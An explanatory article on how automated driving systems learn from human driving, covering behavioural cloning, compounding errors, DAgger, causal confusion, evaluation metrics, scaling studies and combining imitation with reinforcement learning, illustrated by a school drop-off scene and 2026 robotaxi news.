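# Learning to Drive from People: Demonstrations, Human Judgement and the Norms of Cautious Driving

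## What is a driving policy learned from people, and what is a driving norm?

An automated driving system (ADS) consists of sensors and software that perform the whole task of driving without a human driver, at least within set conditions such as a mapped part of a city. Much of its behaviour comes from people, because engineers train these systems on recordings of human driving, refine them with human judgements about good and bad driving, and hold them to rules that humans wrote. Engineers therefore have to work out how to build human behaviour into the system, and also which behaviour should set the standard, since people drive in many ways and not all of them deserve copying.

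One morning, parents are parked nose to tail along the kerb outside a primary school, some with their engines running. A car comes up behind them. Its driver, human or computer, has to work out that the line is not a traffic jam, that passing it means putting two wheels over the centre line, and that there may be children in the gaps between the parked cars. Most adults would slow down, pull out, and watch the gaps and the doors. The parked cars block the driver's view, which engineers call an occlusion. The children are vulnerable road users, a term for anyone on or near the road without a vehicle's protection, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or wheelchair user.

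### What the car has to do

The classical design splits driving into stages. Perception turns camera images, radar echoes and laser measurements into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where each object will go. The silver estate car will probably stay put, for example, but its rear door may open. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. Claire Sands, a public affairs manager at the robotaxi company Waymo, summarised these stages in Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), saying that if a child comes in front of the car, the lidar (a laser scanner) can identify the child, project the child's path and steer around, faster than a human could. She attributes every step to the lidar, but it only takes measurements, and software does the rest. Her example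 also starts with the child already in view, so it leaves out the harder question outside the school of how fast the car should have been going before then.

The driving policy is the part of the system that maps what the car perceives to what it does next, usually a planned path and speed. It can be written as a function, *a* = π(*s*), where *s* is the situation and *a* is the action. In the classical design, engineers wrote most of this function by hand as rules. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), who surveyed more than 270 papers in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, judge that such rules are often ineffective because driving involves so many different situations. They describe the alternative, an end-to-end system, as one trainable program that runs from raw sensor data to a plan, so training can adjust every stage to improve the final driving. Engineers find it harder to trace a fault to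 a particular stage of such a system. The two designs overlap, since several of the strongest systems in the survey keep separate modules for perception and prediction but train them all together.

Driver assistance and driverless operation can share most of their software, but they differ in whether someone in the car is responsible for stepping in. With driver assistance, a person behind the wheel watches the road and has that responsibility, so they can brake if the software misjudges the school queue. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has that job. The two are easy to confuse at Tesla, which sells cars with self-driving features to the public and also runs its own robotaxis, some with nobody in the driver's seat. Its San Francisco Bay Area service was still supervised in November 2026, according to the Hindi-language Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

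Driverless cars still get human help. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises the car but does not steer it. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used figures from the state's regulator to count 161,824 remote assistance stops by Waymo cars in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles.

### Four kinds of human input

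People can shape a policy in four ways, and the information differs each time.

- A demonstration is a recording of a person driving. It gives the machine an example of what to do in the situations that the driver happened to meet, and it leaves out the driver's reasons, along with every situation that a competent driver never gets into.
- A correction is a person's intervention in something the policy did, as when a test driver brakes beside the school because the car has not. It marks an error in a situation that the policy itself brought about. It leaves out the errors that nobody noticed, and usually also what alarmed the person.
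- A comparison or rating is a verdict on behaviour: someone watches two ways of passing the queue and picks the better one, or gives each a score. Training on such verdicts is preference learning. A verdict captures judgements that people can make about driving they could not perform themselves, but a preference for one plan over another does not establish that either was safe.
- A written rule fixes what must or must not happen, even in situations that nobody has recorded. It leaves out whatever its author failed to foresee, and it leaves the machine to establish whether the rule applies. "Slow down when children are present" does nothing for a car that cannot tell a child from a bollard.

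The most direct use of demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy by supervised learning to predict the recorded human action in each situation. Chen and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\; \ell(\pi_\theta(s), a)$$

where the pairs (*s*, *a*) come from the recordings, θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network, and ℓ measures the distance between the policy's action and the driver's. Nothing in this formula refers to safety, law or children. A policy scores well on it exactly as far as it does what the driver did, and only in the places where drivers took the car; once its own small errors carry it elsewhere, it faces situations that its training data did not cover, a mismatch that researchers call covariate shift.

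Engineers can also express what people want as a reward, a number that scores behaviour. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, then trains the policy to maximise that reward. Engineers can write the reward by hand or infer it from demonstrations, by searching for a rule that scores the expert's driving highest. Chen and colleagues note that hand-written rewards in driving research tend to cover little more than progress and collision avoidance, and that such simple designs can encourage risky behaviour. For example, a car that passes a school at full speed would still receive the full reward whenever no child steps out.

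### Law, convention and care

A driving norm is a standard of conduct on the road, and the word covers three rather different things.

Some norms are laws. In the United States, a driver approaching a stopped school bus with flashing red lights must stop. A tester can check a car's log against the text of a law, but that does not make the law easy to build into a driving policy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to establish whether a software fix had failed to stop them from passing such buses. The original defect could make a car slow or stop for the bus and then drive on.

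Other norms are conventions. At a four-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign, drivers generally understand that whoever arrives first goes first. Traffic codes cover part of this, and drivers settle the rest by edging forward, hanging back or waving each other through. A car that waited until it was certain of the other drivers' intentions might never leave. A convention works because drivers expect each other to follow it, so a car with its own rule, however sensible, would confuse the others.

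Drivers are also expected to take care. The speed limit outside the school is only a maximum, and no sign gives the right speed for a particular morning. A careful driver stays well below the limit because children are about, and slows further on seeing an open door or a ball. Taking care means responding to what might happen as well as what is in view. The same regulator had opened a separate investigation in January, after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

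One manoeuvre can fall under all of these at once. To pass the queue, the car may have to cross a line that the law forbids crossing. Local convention may be that everyone crosses it, while a careful driver would do so only at low speed and with the oncoming lane clear.

The norms also differ in how much a machine can learn about them from recordings. Recorded driving is good evidence of conventions, because a convention largely consists of what drivers do. It is weaker evidence of the law than the statute is, since people break traffic laws every day. Care is hard to learn from recordings because precautions seldom visibly change how a trip turns out. Recordings of the driver who passed the school at 30 miles per hour and the one who passed at 15 will almost always show equally uneventful trips.

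### What drivers did, and what they ought to have done

A recording shows what a driver did but not whether it was right, and the people who collect the data do not usually try to decide that. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) asked the drivers who gathered data for an experimental car at the chip company NVIDIA to stay fully attentive but otherwise to "drive as they usually do", so the network learned from their usual driving.

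A policy trained to imitate drivers can fail to reproduce even what they usually do. Suppose that half of all drivers pass the school at 30 miles per hour and half at 15, in situations that look identical to the sensors. If training penalises the squared difference between the policy's speed and the recorded speed, the lowest penalty comes from driving at the average, 22.5 miles per hour, a speed that no driver chose and nobody judged to be right.

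The data also don't record the driver's reasons. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes an example from around 1990 involving ALVINN, an early neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained it to imitate a person driving on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. The network then drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on the left, the van swerved from one side of the road to the other. When Pomerleau examined the network's internal representation, he found that it had only weak detectors for the road itself and relied heavily on the ditch. The recorded steering was equally consistent with following the road and with keeping the ditch on the right.

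The same could happen outside the school. Drivers slow down there, perhaps because of the children, a warning sign, a speed hump or the car in front braking. On term-time mornings these all occur together. A policy that tied its slowing to the row of parked cars would match the recordings closely, but in the afternoon it would keep its speed past children walking home along an empty kerb. More recordings of the same mornings would not expose the error, but recordings in which only some of the possible causes are present might, and so might a person who states the reason for slowing.

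### From ALVINN to the driverless services of 2026

Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version of the network on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads rather than on a human's driving. Each picture was paired with the curve that would bring the vehicle back to the middle of the road, so the standard of correct driving was a very simple one that Pomerleau chose himself. The network steered a van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau foresaw that a network learning from live human driving would need examples of recovering from mistakes as well as of accurate driving.

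Soon afterwards, Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described training the network from a human driver. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for some five minutes while the network learned to match the steering. For each camera image, the software made 14 more, as if the van stood a little to the left or right, and adjusted the steering to match. This supplied the missing examples of how to recover after drifting off course. The driver's momentary slips also entered the training data, so Pomerleau replaced some old examples at random to keep such errors from building up. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

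NVIDIA's car of 2016 applied the same idea with far more data and computing power. Bojarski and colleagues collected about 72 hours of driving, kept the stretches in which the driver stayed in lane, and trained a network of about 250,000 parameters with the human steering angle as its only training signal. They first tested it in a simulator that altered recorded video to match the network's own steering. This is closed-loop testing, in which the policy's actions affect what it sees next; open-loop testing only compares its plan with the human's recorded path. On a typical drive on New Jersey roads, the car then steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The remaining 2% is more than a minute in every hour, so the car still needed a person at the wheel. The network only produced steering commands, so it could not have learned how fast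 to pass a school.

Chen and colleagues date a turning point to around 2021, when researchers began to combine several kinds of sensor with newer network designs. Commercial services have grown quickly since. According to *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 a week in 2026. By then it served 15 markets, including San Francisco, Phoenix, Nashville and Tampa. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October and attributed the expansion plan to unnamed sources.

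Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in mid-2025 and by November 2026 offered rides in eight cities in Texas and Florida, in addition to its supervised service in California. On 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless cars and Waymo had 1,321, though Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cautions that a registered car may not be carrying riders. But Waymo has driven much further. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports more than 200 million miles for Waymo, while Tesla claims more than 10 million, which may or may not include supervised driving.

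Apollo Go, owned by the technology company Baidu, is China's largest operator. IT之家's *百度 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 13.95 亿元，同比扭亏为盈* (2026) reports that it runs fully driverless in 30 cities worldwide and has completed more than 390 million kilometres of automated driving. These figures need confirming because they come from a machine-written summary that overstates Baidu's cloud revenue a thousandfold compared with the company's own results (Baidu, 2026).

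Developers still train the driving systems in these fleets on human driving, and increasingly on simulation. The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* reports that Tesla trains an end-to-end network on video of people driving, while Baidu says its new simulator can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day.

Scale has not solved the problem of norms. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article, reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 after two incidents on consecutive days, and that the company suspended commercial freeway rides in every market. In one incident, three cars drove into an active construction zone. In the other, highway patrol cars were deliberately holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and a Waymo car tried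 to go around them. Most drivers would immediately understand that they should stay behind the patrol cars, although no road sign requires it, and recordings of ordinary driving probably contain very few examples of this situation.

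## How does a machine learn to drive by copying recorded human driving, and where does copying fail?

In a common version of behavioural cloning, the network gives a probability to every action it could take, and training raises the probability of the action that the driver took. Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, describe this as maximising the log-probability of the recorded actions, which amounts to minimising

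$$L(\theta) = -\sum_j \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid z_j)$$

where *z*ⱼ is what the sensors registered at moment *j*, *a*ⱼ is what the driver did, and θ again stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network.

Outside the school, a driver comes up behind the parked cars and slows gently. If the software allowed only four actions, a half-trained network might give speeding up a probability of 0.10, holding speed 0.55, slowing gently 0.30 and braking hard 0.05. The driver slowed gently, so the loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. The training software calculates how each number inside the network affects that loss, then shifts them all slightly to lower it. The next time this moment comes up, slowing gently might get 0.33, for a loss of 1.11. Real systems repeat this over millions of moments and use finer actions, which Grislain and colleagues sort into 256 bins.

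The loss depends only on the probability of the recorded action. It would still be 1.20 if the network had put all its remaining probability on speeding up, or all of it on braking hard, although speeding up is far worse beside a school. This form of training avoids the averaging problem, because the network can give 15 and 30 miles per hour a probability of one half each and the speeds in between almost none. But the car still has to pick a speed, and nothing in the training favours the lower one.

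### How small errors grow

During training, the car is always where a person put it. Once the policy drives, its own actions determine what it perceives next, so its inputs can differ from those it was trained on. This mismatch is called covariate shift. Suppose the policy passes the first parked car 20 centimetres closer than the human driver would have. The view is now slightly unlike anything in the recordings, so the next prediction is a little less reliable, and the car may drift closer still.

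Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let ε be the probability, at each step, that the policy chooses a different action from the driver, measured on the driver's own trips. Let the drive last *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The policy has *T* opportunities to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. In the worst case it never finds its way back, and pays the full cost for up to *T* remaining steps. The extra cost can therefore reach about ε × *T* × *T*:

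$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

where *J* is the expected total cost of a drive and π* is the human's policy.

At ten decisions a second, *T* = 100 is ten seconds of driving. With ε = 0.001, the formula allows an extra cost of at most 0.001 × 100² = 10, the equivalent of ten entirely bad steps. A policy that never recovered from its first mistake would stay below this limit, spending on average about 4.9 of the 100 steps off course. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the limit would be 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Doubling the drive to 20 seconds raises the first limit to 40 and the second to 0.2.

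More recordings of good driving may not help much, because a good driver rarely gets into the situations where the policy needs guidance. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, that collects guidance in exactly those situations:

1. The expert drives, and the software trains a first policy on the recording.
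2. That policy drives, mistakes included, and the software records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action that he or she would have taken.
4. The software adds the labelled situations to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and returns to step 2.

The extra cost then grows roughly as *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With *u* = 1, this gives the 0.1 in the example. *u* is small for a drift of 20 centimetres, which a driver can correct within a second or two. When one action can ruin the rest of the drive, for example by causing a collision with a cyclist, *u* may be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears. The ε in this formula measures errors in the situations that the learner reaches, which may be harder to get right than those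 on the expert's trips.

Ross and colleagues tried the method on a kart-racing game with a floating track that karts can fall off. Five times a second, a simple controller chose the steering from a shrunken image of the game. When it learned only from the human's laps, extra laps did not help, because they were all much alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings did not cover that position.

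On a public road, step 2 of DAgger means letting an unfinished policy drive, and step 3 means asking people what they would have done in a car they were not controlling. Chen and colleagues list several end-to-end driving projects that used DAgger anyway. In a simulator, crashes are harmless, and a program with complete data about the scene can act as the expert.

### Does a longer drive always make copying harder?

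The quadratic formula became a standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question whether the penalty for long tasks is really a property of copying. Ross and Bagnell took the error rate ε as given. Foster and colleagues instead take the number of recorded trips, *n*, as given, and work out how well a policy trained on them will perform. If each step can cost up to 1, the gap between policy and expert is at most proportional to

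$$\frac{T \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies that training can choose from. This grows in proportion to *T*, as DAgger's bound does at its best. If the total cost of a trip has a fixed limit however long the trip is, *T* drops out altogether.

The improvement comes from the logarithm in the training objective. Log-probabilities add up along a trip, so the loss for a whole recording measures how likely the policy is to produce the entire sequence of actions. A low loss therefore limits the chance of departing from the expert anywhere on the trip. The older analysis bounded only the average chance per step, then multiplied it to cover the whole trip. Ross and Bagnell's formula is still correct for a given ε.

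The theorem requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates and that one policy apply at every step, so that each moment of a long trip is evidence about the same rule. If training fits a separate policy to each step, the quadratic growth returns. The expert must also always do the same thing in the same situation; for experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable. Human drivers do not fully meet these conditions. They differ from one another, and they react to things that the car's sensors don't register, so no policy that relies on those sensors can match them exactly. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using trained programs as the experts, and found that the imitators' shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

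Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much less favourable result for actions such as steering, which can take any value in a range. The 2010 and 2024 results both rely on the policy matching the expert's action exactly most of the time, which makes sense for a move in chess. But a policy that steers 2.01 degrees when the driver steers 2.00 is almost right, yet if it is off by that much at every step, it never matches exactly and the earlier guarantees no longer apply.

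Simchowitz and colleagues prove that copying can fail even in stable systems, where the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially fast. In some tasks, any smooth policy that always responds to a situation in the same way will make errors when it runs that are exponentially larger than its errors on the training data. As an illustration of exponential growth, a one-centimetre deviation that grows by 10% at each step reaches 1.2 metres after 50 steps and nearly 140 metres after 100.

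Their proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert's reactions keep that expert's world steady but would destabilise the other, and a learner cannot tell from the recordings which world it is in. It could keep both worlds steady by doing nothing, but then it would not be copying the expert. If it does copy, small errors will keep growing in at least one world. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, applying no control gave larger errors at first but eventually smaller errors than every learned policy.

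Diffusion policies, which generate an action by refining random noise in stages, accumulated less error than ordinary cloning. Executing four or eight planned actions before taking a new observation reduced the error further. But if the underlying system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

These results cover the worst case, in systems built to be hard, and they assume that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. Engineers know well how a car responds to the steering wheel, though they know less about how a cyclist will respond to the car. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, yet its error did not grow, so the danger varies from task to task. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works with little compounding of error if the demonstrations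 are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's own reactions keep the system steady.

### Adding mistakes to the data

Pomerleau had already spread out the data in this way around 1990 by shifting camera images. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) applied the idea to whole trajectories at Waymo, using 30 million examples from about 60 days of continuous driving. The network received a simplified overhead picture of the scene, with other road users drawn as boxes, and produced a path for separate software to follow. Pure imitation still failed when a vehicle was parked at the side of a narrow street. The simulated car would get stuck or hit the vehicle when it could have edged past.

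Bansal and colleagues therefore added artificial mistakes to the training data. They took a recorded trajectory, kept its start and end, moved a point near the middle by up to half a metre in each direction, and turned the car's heading by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the altered point, so that the example showed the car returning to its original path. They gave the altered examples one tenth the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve.

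Some of these trajectories ran off the road or into other vehicles. Bansal and colleagues kept them because the recordings contained no crashes, so the network had no other examples of what to avoid. An extra term in the loss penalised any overlap between the car's predicted position and another road user's actual one, and other terms penalised leaving the road. With these additions, the network handled turns and stop signs in a real car. It no longer learned purely by imitation, because engineers had written part of the standard for good driving into the loss.

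### The right action for the wrong reason

More varied positions on the road do not help if the policy relies on a cue that accompanied the driver's action without causing it, as Pomerleau's network did with the ditch. Researchers call this causal confusion. The car's own motion is especially likely to cause this. Bansal and colleagues describe a network that receives the car's recent path as an input. In the recordings, a car that is about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so the network can predict the stop from the slowing without using the sign. When the network drives by itself, no human has begun to brake, so the car never stops. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues hid the past path in half of the training examples, so that the network had to use other cues.

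Copying can also teach a car to stay stopped when it should move. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while the car records ten moments a second. The driver stays put in 299 of those 300 moments and moves off in the last. A policy that follows the rule "if stationary, remain stationary" is right 99.7% of the time without using the colour of the light, but a car that follows it may never start again once it stops. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, named this the inertia problem after observing it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

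Withholding the car's speed from the network would leave it unable to determine whether to speed up or brake to reach a given speed. Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed as an input and also trained the network to estimate it from the camera image. This encouraged the network to learn visual signs of how fast a car should be going, such as free space ahead or the colour of a traffic light. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that a method that cures inertia may also move the car at the wrong moment and cause a collision.

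Codevilla and colleagues found other limits with a test called NoCrash, in which the car had to reach a destination in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic, and any significant collision ended the attempt. The demonstrations came from a program with full knowledge of the scene, so bad human habits could not explain the results. No method they tested handled dense traffic reliably. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations helped little and could make driving in unfamiliar surroundings worse, because most of the extra data repeated the same few simple behaviours. Two networks trained on identical data could also drive quite differently, depending on their random starting values and the order of the examples.

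### When the driver and the car perceive different things

Copying can also fail because the driver had information that the car lacks. Grislain and colleagues call this difference in observation an imitation gap. In their example, a policy learns from drives in clear weather and then has to drive in fog. The recorded drivers went fast because they could see far ahead, so their speed is not sensible in fog. The car should slow down and react to whatever appears, but nobody in the recordings had to do that.

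A driver can hear a horn that a car without microphones misses, while the car's sensors may register something in the driver's blind spot. For example, a recording made outside a school might include a child between two parked cars who was clearly visible to the roof-mounted laser scanner, and a driver who didn't slow down because he never saw her. Behavioural cloning would treat his speed as the correct response to a visible child.

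Grislain and colleagues first demonstrated the gap in a maze. The expert knew where the goal was and always walked straight to it. The imitator could see only its immediate surroundings, so it needed to explore, but the demonstrations included no exploration. This imitator did poorly, whereas one that learned from an expert with the same narrow view quickly reached the best possible score.

Grislain and colleagues then built a driving version from Waymo's public recordings of city traffic. They trained policies on 152,808 scenes of about nine seconds each and tested them in simulation on another 44,097, controlling only the car that had made the recording. One policy received everything the sensors had recorded. Five others had a handicap, such as a field of view only a few metres deep or a position blurred by random error. For each of the six, they compared cloning alone with cloning plus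 reinforcement learning, which used a simple penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which each problem occurred at least once.

| What the policy could perceive | Collision, cloning alone | Collision, with penalties | Off road, cloning alone | Off road, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2 | 21.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Own position blurred | 22.3 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
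| Other vehicles hidden at random | 23.0 | 21.7 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Circle of 6 metres | 23.5 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Circle of 4 metres | 24.3 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| 120-degree cone of 4 metres | 25.2 | 24.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

The penalties helped in nearly every comparison. Policies trained with them braked hard when something entered their narrow view, which the human drivers had seldom needed to do. Grislain and colleagues conclude that better policies existed for these limited views but cloning had not found them.

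The figures support a weaker conclusion about the imitation gap itself. The worst handicap raised cloning's collision rate by only three percentage points, and the car left the road less often with either circular view. Even the policy given everything in the recordings collided in more than one scene in five. Grislain and colleagues point out that this policy also has an imitation gap, since recorded data never match what a person perceives. But reinforcement learning also lets a policy practise in situations created by its own errors, so part of the improvement may come from reducing covariate shift. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

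### Why a good score can hide bad driving

The easiest way to test a cloned policy is the open-loop test, which needs only recordings. A common measure is the average distance between the planned path and the path that the human drove. In one variant, minADE (minimum average displacement error), the policy proposes several paths and the tester counts only the one closest to the human's:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert y^k_t - \hat{y}_t \rVert$$

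where *y*ᵏₜ is the position at time *t* on the *k*-th proposed path and *ŷ*ₜ is where the human was.

Such a test puts the car back on the human's path before every prediction, so errors cannot accumulate. A policy with the inertia problem scores almost perfectly at every red light. The score also depends only on how far the plan is from the human's path, so a plan that passes half a metre closer to a child scores the same as one that passes half a metre further away. And minADE scores only the best of several proposals, when the car might have followed one of the others.

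A cautious plan can have a large error. Suppose the recorded driver passed the school at 30 miles per hour and the policy plans to pass at 15. Over an 11-second plan, the car falls about 74 metres behind the recorded car, for an average error of about 37 metres. A plan that matched the driver's speed but passed a metre closer to the children would have an average error of only one metre.

Closed-loop tests expose compounding errors and cars that fail to start moving. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) cites earlier work by Codevilla and others finding that scores on recorded data correlated only weakly with how well the policies drove. It adds that the problem is worst for policies that receive the car's own speed or previous commands, because every extra input makes the car more likely to encounter a combination of inputs that the training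 data barely covered. Closed-loop results, however, depend on how realistically the simulated road users react.

### What half a million hours of driving bought

Much of this evidence comes from games, small networks or modest amounts of data, so copying might work better at a larger scale. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, using 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving, over 6,000 times as many hours as NVIDIA used in 2016. Waymo's safety drivers did all of this driving manually. The team filtered the recordings for variety and cut them into 541 million examples, each with five seconds of history and 11 seconds of future to predict.

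The network predicted the movements of eight road users at once, including the Waymo car. It chose each small movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next word. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the coarseness of this list may limit compounding errors, because the network does not have to predict exact values.

They trained 84 models, the largest with 118 million parameters, and looked for the best use of each computing budget. As the amount of computation *C* rose, the loss fell along a curve of the form

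$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

with a negative exponent *b*, so that the first term shrinks towards zero and *L*∞ remains. That remainder may reflect how unpredictable people are, or it may come from limits in the data and in the description of the scene. With ten times the computation, the best model had about four times as many parameters and learned from nearly three times as many examples. It was still about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same budget. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving needs so much data relative to model size partly because most recordings show uneventful behaviour, such as going straight, and rare manoeuvres take a long time to accumulate.

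The network could also learn from drivers other than Waymo's own. When Baniodeh and colleagues left the Waymo car's path out of the training examples and used only the movements of surrounding road users, the network still predicted the Waymo car's path reasonably well. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations. Waymo's own cars recorded all these observations, so footage from other sources may be less useful. A network trained this way also picks up the habits of whichever drivers were nearby.

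Open-loop errors fell steadily with more computation. To find out whether the driving also improved, the team briefly retrained the models to follow a route. The models then drove in 30-second simulated scenes, making ten decisions a second. Some of the other road users replayed their recorded movements, while others followed learned policies and could react. The number of failed scenes also fell with more computation, along a similar curve.

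This conflicts with the earlier findings that open-loop scores are a poor guide to driving. Baniodeh and colleagues explain that those studies compared systems that differed in many ways at once, such as architecture and training objective, whereas theirs changed only the scale of a single simple design. Both findings can hold, because a lower open-loop error may well indicate better driving when comparing small and large versions of the same network but reveal very little when the networks have different designs. The result is also compatible with that of Codevilla and colleagues, who found that extra data helped so little. They had up to 100 hours from one simulated town, while Waymo filtered its recordings for variety and enlarged its models along with the data. Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge that their range of training compute was too small to establish a scaling law for either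 the open-loop or the closed-loop results.

A scene counted as a failure if the policy caused a collision or travelled significantly further or less far than the human driver. The closed-loop score therefore still rewards likeness to the recorded driver. If that driver passed the school at 30 miles per hour, a policy that slowed to 15 could fail the scene.

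## What is gained by adding rewards and simulated practice to human data?

Recordings of good driving contain almost no collisions, but a policy can learn to avoid them from a reward. In a simulator, the policy can clip the parked cars outside the school thousands of times without hurting anyone, losing points each time. Reinforcement learning then makes the actions that led to the collision less likely, including a speed chosen several seconds earlier. This practice also reduces covariate shift.

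But a reward covers only what its author thought to score. A reward for reaching the destination without hitting anything doesn't specify which side of the road to use, who goes first at a junction or how much room to give a cyclist. People settle these matters by convention, and the basic reason to use recordings of human driving alongside rewards is that they contain many examples of those conventions.

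### Waymo's experiment of 2022

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tried the combination at Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. They trained one policy to maximise a weighted sum:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the expected total reward *R* of a drive, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The second is the cloning objective, computed on the recordings *D*, and λ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy in situations the recordings cover well, while the reward mostly guides it elsewhere.

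Because imitation would take care of ordinary driving, the reward could be very simple. One part discouraged leaving the road: the penalty began within a metre of the road edge and grew to at most 2. The other discouraged collisions:

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d - 1,\; 0)$$

where *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle. A car that passes the school queue with 1.5 metres to spare loses nothing, one that passes at 40 centimetres scores −0.6, and one that touches a parked car scores −1. Speed does not appear in the formula, so passing at 30 miles per hour costs no more than passing at 15. Nor, as the paper defines *d*, do pedestrians, although the tests counted contact with any object as a collision. Any caution about hidden children would have to come from the recordings.

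To find where the reward helped most, Lu and colleagues cut the driving into ten-second segments and trained a separate network to estimate how likely one of Waymo's planning programs was to have a collision or near miss in each. They compared policies on segments of different difficulty, counting a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. On the hardest segments, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone and 40% fewer than reinforcement learning alone.

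Cloning got much worse when Lu and colleagues trained it only on the hardest 1% of segments, but the combined method still performed well. This fits the idea that a reward matters most where demonstrations are scarce. The policy trained on reward alone swerved more and accelerated abruptly, because nothing in its reward discouraged either.

The other road users in these tests replayed their recorded movements and could not react. Lu and colleagues argue that imitation partly makes up for this, because a policy that stays close to the recorded path keeps the replayed traffic plausible. The experiment therefore could not reward a very different but better way of handling the scene. Waymo says that, to its knowledge, *Imitation Is Not Enough* was the first work in driving to combine imitation and reinforcement learning using large amounts of real human data. This research dates from 2022, and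 Waymo's present cars may combine the two methods quite differently.

### Driving with copies of oneself

Simulated practice needs other road users who respond to the policy being trained. In self-play, copies of that policy control them, so the traffic becomes more competent as the policy does, and nobody has to record or program the other drivers.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple took simulated practice furthest in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, produced 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and the policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres in all. Although the policy never learned from a human recording, they report that it beat earlier systems in recorded real-world scenes with human traffic and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

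People still shaped Gigaflow's driving policy through the reward. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms, along with randomised simulation conditions, to produce cautious and natural driving. They consider such tuning laborious and brittle because it is hard to work out in advance which reward will produce the behaviour people want.

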